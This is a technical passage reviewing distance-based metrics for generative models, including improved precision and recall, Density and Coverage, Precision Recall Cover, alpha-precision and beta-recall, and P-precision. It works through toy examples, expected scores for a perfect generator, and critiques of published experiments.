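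The score for a perfect generator also varies with the data. For two identical Gaussians in 64 dimensions, Naeem and colleagues got a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.67. They note that there is no simple formula for the expected value, because whether a sample lies in one ball is not independent of whether it lies in another. Vashist and colleagues also got low scores when they compared 10,000 real ImageNet images with other sets of real ImageNet images. With k = 1, precision was 0.51 and recall was 0.52. With a larger comparison set of 50,000 images, precision was still 0.51 and recall was 0.50.

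An improved precision of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the generated samples are good. An evaluator can get a reference value by scoring one set of real samples against another with the same encoder, sample sizes and k. A generator that favours typical samples can exceed this value, so it is not an upper limit.

### Why researchers still report it

Researchers still use improved precision and recall in large part because it lets them compare their results with earlier work. In *ROMS-IMLE*, Vashist and Li (2026) report it alongside FID for a single-step image generator. They chose the standard code, Inception-v3 embeddings and k = 3 because most earlier papers on image generation used them, and they computed the scores themselves for models that lacked them. They also wanted to measure poor fidelity and poor diversity separately, since FID combines the two. On CIFAR-10, their model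 had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.80, while the best values among the five other models were 0.70 and 0.60. Three of those five models had better FID scores than theirs. Later in 2026, Vashist and Li co-wrote the criticism in *The Fault in Our Metrics* with other researchers.

Precision and recall scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* copies its scores for older models from earlier papers and lists the GAN StyleGAN-XL with a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.53 on ImageNet. Vashist and Li list 0.81 and 0.49 for the same GAN with truncation, and 0.92 and 0.26 without it. They warn that differences in protocol between papers, including different weights for the Inception network, can shift the scores. A difference of a few hundredths between two papers is therefore weak evidence that one generator is better.

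The measure needs only embeddings and distances, so it has also been used beyond photographs. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) applies it with k = 5 to images of single cells, because a combined FID-style score can look good when other measures show weak results. On blood cells exposed to signalling proteins, *Scalable Single-Cell Gene Expression Generation with Latent Diffusion Models* reports a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.000 for an existing model called CPA, compared with 0.58 and 0.63 for one version of its own model. CPA's scores resemble those of a fully truncated StyleGAN, which suggests that CPA generates plausible cells with very little variety. The zero recall may overstate the loss of variety, though, because in high dimensions even a modest contraction of the generated samples towards the centre can bring recall close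 to zero.

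## Counting samples inside real balls: Density, Coverage and Precision Recall Cover

Naeem and colleagues proposed Density and Coverage as replacements for improved precision and recall. Both metrics still use nearest-neighbour balls, but only around real samples, so a stray generated sample can no longer create an oversized ball. Density, the fidelity metric, counts how many balls contain each generated sample instead of checking whether any ball does.

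With the same notation as before,

Density = (1/(kM)) Σ_j Σ_i 1[Y_j lies in B(X_i, r(X_i))]

Coverage = (1/N) Σ_i 1[B(X_i, r(X_i)) contains at least one Y_j].

Density is the average number of real balls containing a generated sample, divided by k. Coverage is the share of real balls that contain at least one generated sample. Naeem and colleagues chose real balls because they expected fewer outliers among real samples than among generated ones. This choice also saves computation, since someone comparing many generators on the same data computes the balls only once.

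### The ten points again

With k = 1, the real balls from the ten-point example contain these generated points:

| Real point | Its ball | Generated points inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0.4 and 1.6 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2 to 4 | none |
| 10 | 3 to 17 | 6, 8.5 and 12 |

The last column has seven entries, so Density is 7/5. Four of the five balls contain something, so Coverage is 4/5.

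With k = 1, Density is 7/5, which is no closer than the improved precision of 5/5 to the 2/5 that seemed reasonable by eye. The outlier at 10 adds 3/5 to both scores, because dividing by k changes nothing when k is 1. With k = 2, removing the outlier lowers Density from 0.9 to 0.6, but still lowers precision from 1 to 2/5. In general, one outlier's ball can add at most 1/k to a generated sample's Density score.

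Coverage does solve recall's problem with generated outliers. In the previous section, a generator that produced 0.4 and 1.6 raised its recall from 3/5 to 5/5 by also producing 20. Its Coverage is 3/5 with or without that point, because 20 lies outside every real ball.

### What a perfect generator should score

Unlike improved precision and recall, Density and Coverage each have a simple expected value when the real and generated distributions are identical, and that value is the same for any continuous distribution in any number of dimensions.

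A perfect generator's samples lie in k real balls on average, as the previous section showed, so expected Density is exactly 1.

For Coverage, take one real sample and pool the other N − 1 real samples with the M generated ones. Rank the pool by distance from the chosen sample. If the distributions are identical, every order of real and generated samples is equally likely. The ball reaches as far as the k-th real neighbour, so it contains no generated sample only if the k nearest members of the pool are all real. The nearest is real with probability (N − 1)/(M + N − 1). Given that, the second is real with probability (N − 2)/(M + N − 2), and so on. Hence

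expected Coverage = 1 − [(N − 1)(N − 2)…(N − k)] / [(M + N − 1)(M + N − 2)…(M + N − k)].

When the two sets are large and equal in size, each of the k factors is close to 1/2, as in a run of coin tosses, and expected Coverage approaches 1 − 2^(−k):

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Coverage | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.999 |

Naeem and colleagues use this result to choose k, looking for settings that bring expected Coverage above 0.95. With 10,000 samples in each set, they use k = 5, which gives an expected Coverage of 0.969 and is the smallest k that meets the threshold. The threshold is a convention, but the rule stops an evaluator from trying several values of k and reporting the most flattering result. It can't be used to choose k for Density, because the expected value of Density is 1 at every k.

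In the formula, expected Coverage also depends heavily on the ratio of generated to real samples. At k = 5, a perfect generator has an expected Coverage of only 0.60 with one generated sample for every five real ones, but above 0.999 with five generated samples for every real one. Coverage scores are therefore comparable only if the evaluators used the same k and the same ratio.

Experimental results match the theory. For identical Gaussians in 64 dimensions, Naeem and colleagues measured a Density of 1.06 and a Coverage of 0.97. The 1,000-dimensional example in their published code gives the same values after rounding, although improved precision differs widely between the two cases.

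The extra 0.06 in Density is probably sampling noise. In high dimensions, a few generated samples are hubs that lie in many balls, and Density depends on how many hubs a set happens to contain. Park and Kim compared identical 64-dimensional Gaussians 50 times at each of several sample sizes and found that Density varied widely between runs with 10,000 samples or fewer.

The expected value is an average, so a generator can exceed it by chance. With five real and five generated points and k = 1, the formula gives 5/9, or about 0.56, but the flawed generator in the ten-point example has a Coverage of 0.8. Chance matters much less with thousands of samples, but a generator can still exceed the expected value by placing more of its samples where many balls overlap.

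### Outliers and missing modes

The outlying StyleGAN images that inflated recall in Naeem and colleagues' test changed Coverage by less than 2%.

Density is less robust. In Park and Kim's test with a real outlier at −2 on every axis, Density stopped responding once the generator had moved past −1. By then the generated samples lay in few balls other than the outlier's, and that ball alone gives each sample inside it a score of 1/k, or 0.2 at k = 5. Park and Kim also point out that the balls of several outliers can overlap. A sample inside s of them scores s/k, so at k = 5, five outliers can give a bad sample the score of an average good one. Salvy and colleagues found the same weakness in Density, but not in Coverage, in a test with shifted Gaussians.

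Naeem and colleagues tested mode dropping on data with ten modes, removing diversity in two ways. In the sequential version, they dropped one mode after another. In the simultaneous version, they gradually moved generated samples from nine modes into the tenth, so the nine became rare but did not disappear until the end. In this version, recall did not fall until the concentration reached 90%, because a few samples with large balls around them are enough to cover a mode. Coverage fell earlier. Räisä and colleagues later ran both versions independently, and Coverage passed both while improved recall failed the simultaneous one.

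The formula for expected Coverage gives the size of the drop to expect when a generator loses or undersamples modes. Suppose the modes are well separated and the generator is perfect within each. If it drops five of the ten modes, Coverage at k = 5 should be about 0.50. If nine modes each lose half of their samples to the tenth, Coverage should be about 0.88, although nearly as much of the output has moved. It should fall to about 0.44 only when the nine modes have lost 90% of their samples.

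### High Density does not mean high fidelity

A generated sample can lie in all N real balls, so its score can be as high as N/k, or 10,000 with 50,000 real samples and k = 5. Park and Kim compared a standard 64-dimensional Gaussian with narrower ones and got Densities of up to nearly 1,000. At that value, with their 10,000 real samples and k = 5, the average generated sample lay in almost half of the balls. The cause is hubs near the centre, as with the bias in improved precision, but Density counts every ball that contains a hub, whereas precision counts the hub only once.

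Räisä and colleagues found that Density reached around 200 for mismatched distributions but was about 1 for identical ones, so ranking generators by Density would put a mismatched generator above one that reproduced the real distribution exactly.

The same thing can happen with trained models. Cheema and Urner scored a VAE after each round of training on MNIST. Its digits visibly improved, but Density, which reached about 125, tended to fall as training went on. Blurry early digits may lie closer to the centre of the data than sharp ones. Salvy and colleagues attribute another inflated score, a Density of 2.47 for a generator trained on CIFAR-10, to outliers among the real samples.

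Density can equal 1 even when some generated samples are bad. Salvy and colleagues give an example with k = 2 and three generated samples. Two of them lie in three balls each and score 3/2, and the third lies in none and scores 0. The average is 1, the expected score of a perfect generator, although a third of the output is bad. For this reason, their measure, Clipped Density, caps each sample's score at 1.

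### What Coverage leaves out

One generated sample is enough to cover a ball, so further samples in the same ball don't raise Coverage. Suppose half of a generator's output is noise that lies outside every real ball and the other half is perfect. The noise affects Coverage only by reducing the number of useful samples from M to M/2. At k = 5, expected Coverage drops only from 0.97 to 0.87.

One sample can also cover many balls. In the ten-point example, a generator that produces only the values 1 and 3 has a Coverage of 5/5, because 1 lies in the balls around 0, 1 and 2, and 3 lies in the balls around 2, 3 and 10. Its Density is 3. Park and Kim attribute this problem to Coverage not depending on the distances between generated samples. Tightly clustered samples can score high if they fall where many real balls overlap, and widely spread samples can score low.

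Cheema and Urner compared 5,000 MNIST digits with another 5,000 from which they removed one digit class after another. A diversity score should lose about a tenth with each class. Coverage hardly changed until more than two thirds of the classes were gone, whereas improved recall did reflect the loss. Coverage should have fallen steadily according to the calculation for separated modes, so the digit classes were evidently not well separated. A few images of the remaining digits must have fallen inside the balls around images of the missing ones.

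### Requiring several samples per ball

Precision Recall Cover, which Cheema and Urner proposed in 2023, raises the number of samples needed to cover a ball. It has two settings, k′ and k. Each ball's radius is the distance from its centre to the k′-th nearest neighbour, and the ball counts as covered only if it contains at least k samples from the other set.

- Recall Cover is the share of balls around real samples that contain at least k generated samples.
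- Precision Cover is the share of balls around generated samples that contain at least k real samples.

Coverage is the special case of Recall Cover with k = 1. Precision Cover differs more from Density because it puts balls around generated samples again, which Naeem and colleagues had stopped doing.

The ten points are too few for realistic settings, but k = k′ = 2 shows the effect. Precision Cover is 3/5. The generated points at 8.5 and 12 no longer count as good, because their balls each contain only one real point, the outlier at 10, and one is not enough. Recall Cover is also 3/5, because the balls around 2 and 3 each contain only one generated point.

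Setting k equal to k′ is too strict in general. When the real and generated sets are large, equal in size and drawn from the same distribution, a ball that reaches to the k-th real neighbour contains at least k generated samples only half the time, so a perfect generator would score about 0.5. Cheema and Urner recommend setting k′ to 3k, for example k = 3 and k′ = 9. A perfect generator is then expected to score 0.97, by the same coin-toss argument as for Coverage.

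The coin-toss argument also covers regions that a generator produces too rarely. The next table gives the expected share of real samples in such a region that count as covered, assuming equal set sizes and a generator that is otherwise perfect there:

| Frequency relative to the real data | Coverage, k = 5 | Recall Cover, k = 3 and k′ = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1/2 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 1/5 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
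| 1/10 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

Recall Cover responds much more strongly when a region becomes rare. In Cheema and Urner's digit test, it fell by about a tenth for each missing class, as it should.

### The guarantee and its price

Density and Coverage are defined only for samples, whereas Cheema and Urner also define Precision Recall Cover for the distributions themselves. For a real point x, take the smallest ball around x that has probability β under P. The (α, β) Recall Cover is the probability that a random real point's ball has probability at least α under Q. Precision Cover swaps P and Q. β sets how much probability a region must have to be considered, and α sets how much probability the other distribution must put there.

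They prove that suitable small values of α and β bring the two scores as close as desired to ideal recall and ideal precision. They also prove that, for finite samples, a perfect generator scores exactly 1 with high probability if the sets are large enough and k and k′ are suitable. Given enough data, the method also correctly marks an individual sample as covered if the other distribution puts enough probability near it, so the balls that fail can help a developer find where a generator goes wrong.

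However, these conditions are far from normal practice. The proof for a perfect generator requires k to be at least 9[(d + 1) ln(2M) + ln(8/δ)] and k′ to be at least nine times k, where d is the number of dimensions and the guarantee may fail with probability 2δ. For 10,000 generated samples in two dimensions and δ = 0.05, k must be about 313 and k′ about 2,800. In 64 dimensions, k′ must exceed 50,000, five times the size of the set. The theorem gives sufficient conditions, so smaller values may work, but it does not cover k = 3 and k′ = 9.

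The fixed ratio also determines how rare a mode may become before it counts as missing. With very large real and generated sets of equal size, a ratio of 3 makes Recall Cover approach the share of real data that the generator produces at one third or more of its real frequency. In the earlier example, the generator produces two equally common modes 90% and 10% of the time. The second mode appears at a fifth of its real frequency, so Recall Cover approaches 0.5, although ideal recall is 1. Recall Cover approaches ideal recall only if α is small compared with β, which requires a much larger ratio or many more generated samples than real ones.

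When the ratio is fixed, the exact k seems to matter little. Cheema and Urner compared StyleGAN2 faces with real ones and found that their own metric's scores stayed nearly constant as they varied k, while improved precision and recall, Density and Coverage all changed.

They also tested a sphere of real points inside a doughnut of generated points. The two shapes do not touch, so every score should be 0. Precision Cover was 0.02 and Recall Cover 0.00, compared with 0.20 for Density, 0.06 for Coverage, 0.45 for improved precision and 0.80 for improved recall. But when Räisä and colleagues ran their own version, in which each shape took a turn as the real data, Precision Cover failed and Density passed.

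Precision Cover also falls when diversity is lost, which is a further problem with using it to measure fidelity. Salvy and colleagues used CIFAR-10 photographs as both the real and the "generated" set, and gradually replaced nine of the ten generated classes with more photographs from the tenth. Precision Cover dropped, although every image was still a real photograph. As more generated samples fall in one class, they get closer together, so their balls shrink and contain fewer real samples. Once all the output comes from one of ten equally common classes, real samples in that class are a tenth as frequent as generated ones. If the class is well separated from the others, the last row of the table above then applies with the real and generated sets swapped, and Precision Cover should be about 0.07 even though nothing is wrong with the individual images.

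## One-class support estimates: α-precision and β-recall

Improved precision gives a generated sample the same credit whether it falls in the thin tail of the real data or in the middle. In *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2022) introduced α-precision and β-recall, which instead rank data from most to least typical and compare the real and generated distributions at every level of typicality. They wanted scores that would also work for patient records and other data without a standard pretrained encoder. Räisä and colleagues name α-precision and β-recall, together with Density and Coverage, as the most popular metrics today.

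### The most typical share of the data

For any α between 0 and 1, the α-support of a distribution is the smallest region, by volume, that holds a share α of its probability. It fills up from the places where the density is highest, so it can consist of several separate pieces if the data have several modes. Write S_P(α) for the α-support of the real distribution and S_Q(β) for the β-support of the generator. Then

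precision(α) = Q(S_P(α)) and recall(β) = P(S_Q(β)).

α-precision is the share of generated samples among the most typical α of the real data, and β-recall is the share of real samples among the most typical β of the generated data. At α = β = 1 they equal ideal precision and recall.

A perfect generator puts half of its samples in the region that holds half of the real ones, and likewise at every other level, so both curves follow the diagonal. A higher value is therefore not always better. A precision curve above the diagonal means too many generated samples are typical, and one below it means too few are.

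Suppose the real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generator has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.5. The smallest region with half of the real data runs from −0.67 to 0.67. It contains 82% of the generated samples, so α-precision at 0.5 is 0.82. The smallest region with half of the generated data runs from −0.34 to 0.34. It contains 26% of the real samples, so β-recall at 0.5 is 0.26. The generator's only fault is too little variety, yet both the precision and recall curves deviate from the diagonal.

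### Two integrated scores

To get one number per curve, Alaa and colleagues measure the area between the curve and the diagonal. It is at most 1/2, so they double it and subtract the result from 1:

integrated α-precision = 1 − 2 ∫ |precision(α) − α| dα

integrated β-recall = 1 − 2 ∫ |recall(β) − β| dβ.

Both run from 0 to 1, and most papers that report "α-precision" and "β-recall" mean these integrated values. The next table gives them for four generators, computed from the exact distributions, when the real data are standard normal:

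| Generator | precision(0.5) | recall(0.5) | Integrated α-precision | Integrated β-recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the real data | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half as wide | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Twice as wide | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Positive half only | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The integrated scores correctly describe the last generator, which has lost half of the real data and produces nothing implausible. They don't distinguish the two in the middle. One produces too little variety and the other too many extreme values, but both scores are 0.59 for each. When both distributions thin out from the same centre, the recall curve is the mirror image of the precision curve in the diagonal, so the two areas are equal. Each curve changes sides of the diagonal from one generator to the other, but the absolute value removes the sign, much as squaring does in FID,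 so the curves are needed to tell which failure occurred.

### When both curves are diagonal

The paper's first theorem states that both curves follow the diagonal at every level if and only if the real and generated distributions are identical. Ideal precision and recall do not guarantee that the distributions are identical.

The printed proof has a gap. If the precision curve is diagonal, each thin shell between one α-support and a slightly larger one has the same probability under P and Q. It does not follow, as the proof requires, that the distributions agree everywhere, because a generator can put the right amount of probability in each shell but distribute it wrongly within the shell. For standard normal data, a shell consists of two short intervals, one on each side of 0. The generator that produces only positive values puts all of the shell's probability in the right-hand interval,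 and its precision curve is still diagonal.

The theorem still holds for densities without flat stretches, because it requires both curves to be diagonal. On a flat stretch, the smallest region is not unique. Let p and q be the densities of P and Q. Each α-support of the real data is the region where p exceeds some threshold. If the precision curve is diagonal, P and Q give each of these regions the same probability, so p has the same average under both distributions, which means ∫p² = ∫pq. Similarly, a diagonal recall curve gives ∫q² = ∫pq. If these integrals are finite, then ∫(p − q)² = ∫p² − 2∫pq + ∫q² = 0, so p equals q.

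### Estimating the regions with a one-class network

Finding the smallest region with a given probability is hard even when the distribution is known. Alaa and colleagues avoid the search by training a network Φ that packs the real data into a ball, where the regions should be easy to find. They call it a one-class network because it learns from real samples alone, as an outlier detector does. For images and time series it takes the vectors from another encoder as input. The procedure has four steps:

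1. Fix a centre c and choose the network's weights and a radius r to minimize the sum, over all real samples x, of r² + (1/ν) max(0, ‖Φ(x) − c‖² − r²). A smaller ball lowers the first term, but every real sample left outside adds to the second. The two balance when a share ν of the samples is outside, which is 1% at the paper's setting.
2. For each α, find the radius around c that contains a share α of the real embeddings. That ball is the estimated α-support.
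3. Count the share of generated embeddings inside each ball. This gives the precision curve.
4. For recall, keep the share β of generated embeddings closest to their own mean. A real sample counts as covered if at least one of them lies in its nearest-neighbour ball, with k = 5 in most of the experiments.

Alaa and colleagues also tried using a second network, trained on the generated data, to define the regions for recall. The results were similar, but they preferred the neighbour test because a separate network for each generator might bias comparisons between generators.

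Half of the theorem also holds for the estimated precision curve. If the two distributions are identical, about a share α of the generated samples falls inside the ball that holds a share α of the real ones, however the network maps them. Improved precision lacks this property. The network may map its training samples slightly closer to the centre than new real samples, so the share of generated samples inside the ball can be slightly below α.

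A perfect α-precision estimate does not guarantee that the generated distribution matches the real one, because the estimate depends only on how far each embedding lies from one centre. A generator that puts all its samples on one side of that centre, at the right distances, still gets a perfect score. The network also stretches some parts of the data and compresses others, so the smallest region containing a given share of the data in the embedding may not correspond to the smallest such region in the original space. And because the network is trained without generated samples, nothing in its training makes it preserve differences that only those samples would reveal.

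The recall estimate departs further from its definition. At β = 1, step 4 keeps all generated samples and becomes Coverage, so a perfect generator's curve should end at about 0.97 instead of 1 when the sets are equal in size and k = 5. If a perfect generator covers a share c of the real samples at every level of typicality, its curve is cβ and its integrated β-recall is c. With k = 1, the integrated β-recall would be only 0.5, which is about the highest value that Räisä and colleagues observed in 64 dimensions.

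The paper's results suggest a similar ceiling. On MNIST, one GAN's Coverage and improved recall both rounded to 1.00, but its integrated β-recall was 0.55, the highest in the paper's tests on digits and medical data. A curve that ends at 1.00 would have to bend far from the diagonal to give such a low score, whereas a neighbour test with k = 1 would easily explain it. A β-recall of 0.5 may therefore be close to the best possible score and does not mean that the generator has missed half of the data.

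### Authenticity

A program that replays its training data has perfect fidelity and diversity, so Alaa and colleagues add a third score, authenticity, which estimates the share of generated samples that are not copies. For each generated sample, they find the nearest training sample and then that training sample's nearest neighbour in the training set. They count the generated sample as a copy if it is at least as close to the training sample as that neighbour is.

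False alarms remain common even with a large training set, contrary to their argument that they become negligible. A sample from a perfect generator is one more draw from the real distribution, and the test flags it whenever it and its nearest training sample are each other's nearest neighbours. In large sets, the share of such samples equals the volume of one ball divided by the volume of the union of two equal balls, each centred on the other's surface. This share is 2r/3r, or two thirds, on a line and about 62% in two dimensions, and it approaches one half as the dimension grows. A perfect generator that never copies would thus have an authenticity between 1/3 and 1/2, although hubs can change the figure when the dimension is high and the sample small.

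In one experiment, Alaa and colleagues interpret an authenticity of 0.4 as meaning that 60% of patients may have personal information exposed, but a generator that copied nobody could get the same score. It would be fairer to compare the score with the authenticity of real records that the generator never saw.

### What the original experiments found

The central experiment used records of COVID-19 patients in Brazil. Alaa and colleagues trained four generators, fitted a model that predicts death to each synthetic data set, and tested these models on real patients. The generator whose data gave the best predictions was ADS-GAN, a GAN designed to protect patients' identities, followed by WGAN-GP (another GAN), a VAE and a plain GAN. According to the main text, integrated α-precision reproduced this order exactly. Choosing a generator by α-precision led to a predictor with an AUC of 0.79, while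 choosing by ordinary precision led to one with 0.55. (AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, so 0.5 is guessing.)

The scores in the paper's appendix contradict that account:

| Generator | Improved precision | Coverage | Authenticity | Integrated α-precision | Integrated β-recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-GAN | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
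| WGAN-GP | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| VAE | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| GAN | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

Here the plain GAN, the worst of the four for prediction, has the highest α-precision, and ADS-GAN comes third. The two sets of results may come from different runs or different subsets of the records, but together they are weak evidence that α-precision identifies the most useful data. α-precision is more clearly successful on the VAE, which has perfect improved precision and a Density of 1.40. Its α-precision is only 0.48, which shows that its samples do not have the right mix of typical and unusual patients.

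Alaa and colleagues also used the scores, which assess each generated record individually, to discard records that looked like copies or lay outside the chosen region. Filtering ADS-GAN's output this way raised α-precision from 0.77 to nearly 1 and authenticity from 0.59 to 1, as expected, since these were the criteria for keeping a record. It also lowered β-recall from 0.29 to 0.20. The death predictor's AUC, a more independent check, rose from 0.76 to 0.78.

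To test mode dropping, the team generated 1,000 images of each MNIST digit and gradually replaced the digits 1 to 9 with more zeros. Integrated β-recall fell during the replacement, while improved precision and recall did not change until only zeros remained. Integrated α-precision also stayed constant. A fidelity score should stay constant in this test, but the definition of α-precision doesn't guarantee it, as the half-width normal generator showed. It probably did so here because the zeros lay at about the same range of distances from the centre as the other digits.

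Two synthetic tests compared the scores with the earlier measures. In the first, Alaa and colleagues repeated Naeem and colleagues' outlier test on 64-dimensional Gaussians, with the outlier at 1 on every axis. The outlier did not affect the integrated scores, because one extra point among 10,000 can hardly move a quantile. Alaa and colleagues instead argue that the outlier enters the α-support only when α is large, but its distance from the centre is √64 = 8, which is also the typical distance for the real samples.

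In the second test, the real data had two nearby modes and the generator covered both with one wide mode. Improved precision and recall missed the error, as did Density and Coverage. α-precision detected it because, for small α, the α-support consists of two pieces around the real modes and leaves out the space between them, where the generator's distribution peaks.

The scores were less informative on intensive-care time series from a 2020 competition. The winning entry, which just added noise to real records, did get one of the lowest authenticity scores. But several entries that scored 0 on improved precision, Density and Coverage had an integrated α-precision of about 0.5. If all of their samples were outside every ball, the formula would give 0, or 0.5 without its factor of 2. A network that places implausible records at a middling distance from the centre would also produce 0.5.

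On CIFAR-10, α-precision favoured a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, while β-recall and FID favoured StyleGAN2-ADA.

### Tables without the network

Researchers who generate synthetic tables often compute these scores with the software library synthcity, whose "alpha_precision" metric returns α-precision, β-recall and authenticity. The library also has a simpler version that needs no training. It rescales the columns with a scaler fitted to the real data, takes the centre of the rescaled real data as c, and draws the quantile balls around c. *Creation begins with understanding* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this simpler version to compare ten table generators on twelve data sets.

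This version is easier to reproduce, because two evaluators with the same data get the same centre and radii. A perfect generator should still score close to 1. But the balls match the true α-supports only if the rescaled data form a single round cloud that thins out evenly from its centre, and the network can no longer reshape data that do not.

The problem appears in the example of ten points on a line, where the real points 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 have a mean of 3.2. The generated points 0.4 and 6 are both 2.8 from the mean, so they count as equally typical, although 0.4 is inside the cluster and 6 is in the gap. At α = 0.8, the region runs from 0 to 6.4 and contains three of the five generated points. Removing the outlier would move the centre to 1.5, and even at α = 1 the region would run only from 0 to 3 and contain two generated points. If the data have two equally common modes, the centre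 falls between them, and a filter based on distance from the centre would keep the implausible records in the middle first.

The simplified α-precision can also miss errors in the relations between columns. Suppose age and blood pressure are jointly normal with a correlation of +0.9, and a generator reproduces each column perfectly but with a correlation of −0.9. α-precision is still 1, because reversing the sign of one rescaled column does not change any record's distance from the centre. Li and colleagues separately measured the error in pairwise correlations, which would detect this problem. The neighbour test in β-recall should also detect it, because many real records would have no generated record nearby.

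Integrated α-precision also depends on the number of columns. For independent normal columns, a generator whose values are all 5% too close to the mean scores 0.97 with one column, about 0.68 with 64 and about 0.1 with 1,000. In high dimensions, nearly all samples are at almost the same distance from the centre, so a small contraction puts most generated samples closer to the centre than most real ones. With 1,000 columns the two distributions are easy to tell apart, but a score of 0.1 does not mean that 90% of the records are unrealistic.

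Distances also depend on how categories are encoded. If each category has its own zero-or-one column, two records that differ only in one categorical column are √2 apart in Euclidean distance, farther than two records that differ only by the full range of a numerical column scaled from 0 to 1. *XGenBoost* (2026) therefore codes categories as 0 or 1/2 and sums absolute differences, so that a different category counts as much as the full range of a numerical column.

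Published rankings are hard to interpret from either score alone. *Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Score-based Diffusion in Latent Space* (2023) introduced the table generator TabSyn and reported that it had the best α-precision on every data set tested. Some competitors had higher β-recall, but the paper argues that their data were not better, because their α-precision was poor. In *TabKDE* (2026), TabSyn again led on α-precision, while SMOTE, which creates records by interpolating between existing ones, did better on β-recall. The paper suggests that SMOTE's advantage comes from closely mirroring some of its training data. That would raise β-recall, because a real record counts as covered when a generated record is close to it.

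Papers also differ in how they explain the scores. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) describes α-precision as the proportion of synthetic samples within the support of the real data, but this is ideal precision, the value at α = 1. For the half-width normal generator, ideal precision is 1 and the integrated score is 0.59. A reader who applied that description to the integrated score would conclude that 41% of the samples were unrealistic, even though all of them are plausible.

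## Random sub-supports: P-precision and P-recall

α-precision limits the influence of outliers by replacing many local balls with one ball around a centre. Park and Kim kept the local balls and changed the yes-or-no test instead. A finite sample can't show exactly where a support ends, so their measures, P-precision and P-recall, estimate how likely each point is to lie inside it. All the balls also share one size limit, so an outlier cannot have a huge ball of its own. The two scores resist outliers much better than improved precision and recall, but a perfect generator usually scores below 1 and small errors can go almost unnoticed.

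### From membership to probability

Suppose every real sample has a ball of random radius. Each radius is equally likely to take any value between 0 and R, independently of the others. A generated sample at distance d from a real one then lies in its ball with probability 1 − d/R, or 0 if d is greater than R. Multiplying the chances of missing each ball gives the chance of missing all of them, so the chance that at least one ball contains the generated sample Y is

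s(Y) = 1 − Π_i min(1, ‖X_i − Y‖/R).

P-precision is the average of s(Y) over the generated samples. P-recall puts the balls around the generated samples and averages over the real ones. The shared limit R is a times the average k-th neighbour distance of the samples that carry the balls:

R = (a/N) Σ_i r(X_i).

The defaults are k = 4 and a = 1.2. Park and Kim chose k = 4 because it lies between the values used for improved precision (3) and Density (5), and found that k made little difference. Increasing a makes the score more lenient. They chose a = 1.2 because it gave identical distributions a high score without flattening the curve around the point where the distributions match.

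Sykes and colleagues call 1 − d/R a tent kernel because it peaks at the sample and falls linearly to zero at distance R. When the product combines these kernels, each real sample within distance R adds log(R/d) to a total T, and the score is 1 − e^(−T). The score therefore rises a lot with the first few nearby samples and barely changes after that.

Park and Kim derive the formula differently, but their derivation has a flaw. They divide the unknown support into "sub-supports", one for each real sample, and assume that membership in one is independent of membership in another. But they define a sub-support as the part of the support whose nearest real sample is the one in question. A point can therefore belong to only one sub-support, so the events cannot be independent. Taken literally, the definition would give a score of 1 − d/R, based on the nearest real sample alone. The formula does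 hold for random balls, which can overlap, but their independence is still an assumption, and it allows a point with a small chance of lying in each of many balls to score close to 1.

### The ten points with a shared radius

In the ten-point example with k = 1, the real neighbour distances are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 7. Their average is 2.2, so R = 1.2 × 2.2 = 2.64. The next table shows the effect of each of the two changes from improved precision separately. "Own radius" means 1.2 times each real point's neighbour distance.

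| Generated point | Own radius, yes or no | Shared radius, yes or no | Own radius, graded | Shared radius, graded (P-precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| 8.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Average | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

P-precision is 0.53, which is closer to the 2/5 that seemed reasonable by eye than the improved precision of 1 is. With a shared radius, the point at 6 gets no credit because it is far from every real point. With graded credit, the points at 8.5 and 12 get less because they are near only the outlier.

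The outlier still affects the result somewhat. Without it, R would be 1.2 and P-precision 0.33. Averaging spreads an outlier's long distance over the whole set, which gives little protection when the set has five points. P-recall has the same weakness. A generator that produces only 0.4 and 1.6 has a P-recall of 0.46, and adding a stray point at 20 raises it to 0.78 because R grows from 1.44 to 8.32. In a set of 10,000, however, an outlier with 100 times the usual neighbour distance raises R by only about 1%.

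### Tests with outliers

In Park and Kim's test with shifted 64-dimensional Gaussians, one real outlier inflated the improved precision score, but P-precision fell steadily as the generator moved away from the real data in either direction. P-precision was only 0.006 when the generator was centred at −2 on every axis, the same centre as the outlier's distribution.

A rough calculation explains the low value. R is about 10 in this test, while two random draws from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian are typically about 11 apart. Most generated samples were therefore slightly more than R from the outlier, and the rest received very low scores.

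Repeating the test with k = 2, 3 and 5 hardly changed P-precision. Park and Kim also removed the graded score and the shared radius one at a time. Removing either one made the measure more vulnerable to the outlier, though less so than removing both, as in the ten-point table.

Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024), in *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models*, object to shifted-Gaussian tests in general. They argue that ideal precision does not change with the shift, so the desired fall in the score comes from an unsuitable definition and an inaccurate estimator whose flaws offset each other. For P-precision, the fall shows that the generated samples have moved out of range of the real ones, which is useful to know but depends on R.

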